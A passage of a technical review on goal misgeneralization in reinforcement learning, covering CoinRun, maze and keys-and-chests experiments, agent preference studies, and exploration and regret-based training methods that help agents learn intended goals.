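A similar change had less effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The mouse did better in tests as the region grew, but it kept relying on position until the region was quite large.

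### Collecting keys that open nothing

In another maze, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Opening a chest used up one key and gave a reward, while picking up a key gave no reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its return was much lower than in training.

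The agent never encountered a useless key in training. Suppose a training level has K keys and 2K chests. After opening m chests, the agent can hold at most K − m keys, while 2K − m chests remain shut. The shut chests outnumber its keys by at least K, so picking up another key always lets it open another chest.

### What the training levels leave open

The reward function in CoinRun identifies the coin exactly, but the agent sees only images and rewards. To see what it can infer from them, let φ₁ equal 1 when the agent touches the coin and φ₂ equal 1 when it reaches the end of the level, and write the reward as w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. The table compares three pairs of weights:

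| Weights (coin, end) | End of level with coin | Coin in the middle | End of level without coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The game uses the weights in the first row. In the original training levels, however, the coin is always at the end, so all three rows predict the same rewards. (The successor-feature agents in the four rooms avoided this problem when their designers gave them separate features for each kind of object.)

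Exploring the training levels cannot show which weights are right. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of a training level, so an agent with a novelty bonus could visit every ledge without finding a coin in the middle or an end without a coin. In the keys-and-chests maze, no sequence of actions in a training level gives the agent more keys than it can use.

The training data do not favour the wrong goal either, so they cannot explain why the agents learned it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognise or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one. In CoinRun, an agent can move right without recognising the coin, and in the mazes it finds keys more often than it opens chests.

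### Other explanations for the missed coins

**The agent may not notice the coin.** Like Dreamer, PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

The coin may have influenced the policy slightly more than it influenced the critic. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could touch only by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, reports a small advantage of 3.63 percent for its standard agent, but suggests that the agent may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would let it survive longer and run into more coins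 by accident.

It is still unlikely that the agents ignored the coin because they couldn't see it, since they learned to go for it when it was placed randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. That explanation also doesn't fit the maze with chests, where the agent recognised both keys and chests and used them correctly.

After the coin was moved, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, so they had not lost those abilities. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for distinguishing a loss of ability from the pursuit of a wrong goal. It compares how probable a path is under a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal and under a mixture of simple rules that turn each observation into an action. If the path is more probable under the first mixture, the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

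They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for one that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it does not directly classify the CoinRun agents. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition requires low reward but does not formally specify what counts as low.

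The agent may have learned to go right or to reach the end wall instead of to get the coin, and these two goals produce the same behavior in an ordinary CoinRun level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

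### When colour and shape point to different objects

Features other than position can also coincide with a reward. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. We can't tell from the training reward whether this choice is wrong, because the designer could have meant either "yellow things" or "lines".

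Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve of the agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

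1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If two objects' scores differ by 2, for example, the agent chooses the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had required this consistency, so the result supports describing these agents as having preferences.

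Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because a feature's influence also depended on the particular shape or colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest.

The order of training also mattered, because agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that learns to find red crosses and then red rings may keep relying on red and learn little about rings. Correcting a goal late in training may therefore be harder than teaching the right one from the start, although these experiments changed the object and not its position.

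### Starting away from the usual path

Exploration can improve generalisation when the training levels contain information that the agent needs in testing but misses on its usual route. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrated this on a 5-by-5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent always started in one corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away. The agent received a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step. The best possible return in the test was therefore 1.72, while an agent that never reached the goal would receive −10 over the 250-step limit.

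Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. Both agents used Q-learning with a table, so neither could generalise from one square to another. One used ε-greedy exploration. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far and N is how often the agent has tried the action in that state. With the best setting, c = 45, an action tried ten times has a bonus of about 37 at step 1,000, and one tried 100 times has a bonus of about 12. No return can exceed 2, so during training the agent mostly chose whatever it had tried least. In the test, it ignored the bonus and followed the learned values.

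Both agents quickly learned the training task. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the count-based agent also reliably learned the best route from the new corner. The ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely, even at its best setting of ε = 0.9. Random moves keep bringing the agent back to squares near the start, so it learns the values of distant squares slowly.

Even without better exploration, two methods that learn from whole episodes beat the ε-greedy agent, probably because they pass value back to rarely visited squares after one success. The count-based agent still did better than both.

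Jiang and colleagues then developed EDE, a method for neural networks. It trains several estimates of the possible returns and favours actions for which the estimates differ, but is designed to ignore randomness that more data would not remove. On the 16 Procgen games, its median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the learner it was based on.

The comparison with PPO is less favourable. EDE had a higher average test score in eight of the games and a lower one in the other eight. The table shows five of them, after 25 million steps. Heist is the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted for keys and chests:

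| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

In CoinRun and Maze, EDE was already behind in training, so its low test scores do not show that exploration harmed generalisation. In Heist, it matched PPO in training but did worse in the test. Jiang and colleagues note that methods based on action values generally do poorly on Maze, Heist and two other games that require long-term planning. These tests all used the ordinary games, where CoinRun's coin is always at the end, so they do not show whether EDE would help an agent find a moved coin.

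### Explore first, then solve the level

On Jiang and colleagues' grid, the agent could have visited the test's starting square during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call such states reachable (a word Cornelisse uses differently), meaning that some policy could encounter them in the training levels. They wanted to know whether exploration also helps with unreachable states, such as those in a maze with different doors.

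The first example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. In each of the four training levels, the background is a different colour and the agent starts at the end of a different arm. Along the shortest paths, the colour always indicates the correct direction, so an agent can learn "go down when the screen is blue" without using its own position. A PPO agent solved all four levels but could not reliably solve new ones with a white background.

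However, the agent can also travel from one arm to another within a level. The correct direction on a blue screen then depends on the agent's position, so colour is no longer a reliable guide. Exploration can break the link between colour and direction because that link holds only along the best paths. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level whichever route the agent takes, so exploration doesn't separate the two.

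Weltevrede and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps, during which the agent ignores the task reward. The agent then tries to solve the level from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this second part. In the cross-shaped grid, the method greatly improved results on white backgrounds across 100 runs.

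They also tested Explore-Go in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the starting position, the goal and the doorways vary. The agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others with new doorway arrangements. Over 20 runs, Explore-Go improved test results with both DQN and PPO. The comparison counted the exploratory steps, so Explore-Go had fewer steps to learn from.

More exploration did not always improve generalisation. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a technique from EDE that keeps some copies of the agent exploring heavily throughout training. The agent trained this way tried a larger share of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the test levels. When an exploratory move takes an agent somewhere new and it then makes another, it does not learn how well its normal policy would have done from there. When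 the researchers added Explore-Go's exploratory steps to its training data, both its value estimates and its test results got worse.

The method also helped in a three-dimensional maze based on the game *Doom*, where the agent has to find a green vest. The vest had four possible positions in training and 14 in the test, so unlike the coin, it was never tied to a single place. The benefits were less consistent in two robot-control tasks. When the agents observed the robot's position directly, the improvement was small and may have been due to chance. When they learned from images, performance clearly improved in at least one task.

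### Choosing levels by regret

If ordinary training levels cannot separate a coin from its usual place, the designer has to add levels that do, or find a way to make rare ones more common. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied the second option. In their method, one part of the training program chooses levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. The regret of a policy on a level is

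(return of the best policy on that level) − (return of this policy)

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training levels. Suppose also that a policy that always goes to the corner earns 1 on those levels and an average of 0.2 on the rest, where it sometimes meets the cheese on the way. Its overall average is 0.992, only 0.008 below the maximum, so ordinary training may not improve it further. Its regret on the rare levels is 0.8. A program that selects levels with high regret would show the agent mostly those levels, where always going to the corner earns a low average return.

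Choosing the levels with the highest regret would work better than choosing those with the lowest return. If some mazes have no route to the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0 in them, and the agent learns nothing from training on them. Their regret is also 0, so selecting for high regret leaves them out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this difference. If the share of telling levels is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, some policy can count as nearly optimal in training while pursuing the wrong goal, though training may not find that policy. By contrast, if the agent can see the whole level and its policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the policy's return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

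They tested the idea on three kinds of maze, each on a 15-by-15 grid. Random training drew levels from a fixed mixture. The table shows roughly what share of telling levels it needed before the agents learned the intended goal:

| Maze | Usual levels | Telling levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
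| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Selecting levels for regret usually reduced the share needed. In the first maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to high-regret levels to produce similar ones. When given the best possible return on each level, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

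### Where regret selection breaks down

A separate program solved each maze to give ACCEL the best possible return. Most environments have no such program, so ACCEL has to use the highest return the agent has achieved on that level as an estimate. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training in the keys-and-chests maze.

The estimate fails when the agent has not yet discovered the reward. Suppose a level has three chests worth 1 each, but the agent has never opened more than one there. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is 0, while its true regret is 2 before discounting. The program then passes over the kind of level the agent needs. High returns were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the agent still needed to explore even when levels were selected for regret.

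The program also has to be able to produce levels that expose whatever wrong goal the agent learns, though the designer doesn't need to know that goal in advance. When the original mixture contained no such levels, selection alone could not find any, but ACCEL could still succeed if its changes included moving the cheese away from the corner. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may make mistakes there.

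Regret selection can also stop improving an agent too early. On some levels, no policy can reduce regret to zero, for example because the agent cannot see everything it needs. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that regret selection may then keep choosing levels where regret cannot fall further, even though the agent could still improve on others. With their alternative, ReMiDi, agents kept learning where ordinary regret selection had stalled.

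A different approach lets the agent practise in the new environment without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE, which first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then trained on levels where the coin had moved, with no information about reward, and learned to go for the coin. ACE doesn't need a correct reward function for the new levels, but it needs access to them before the final test.
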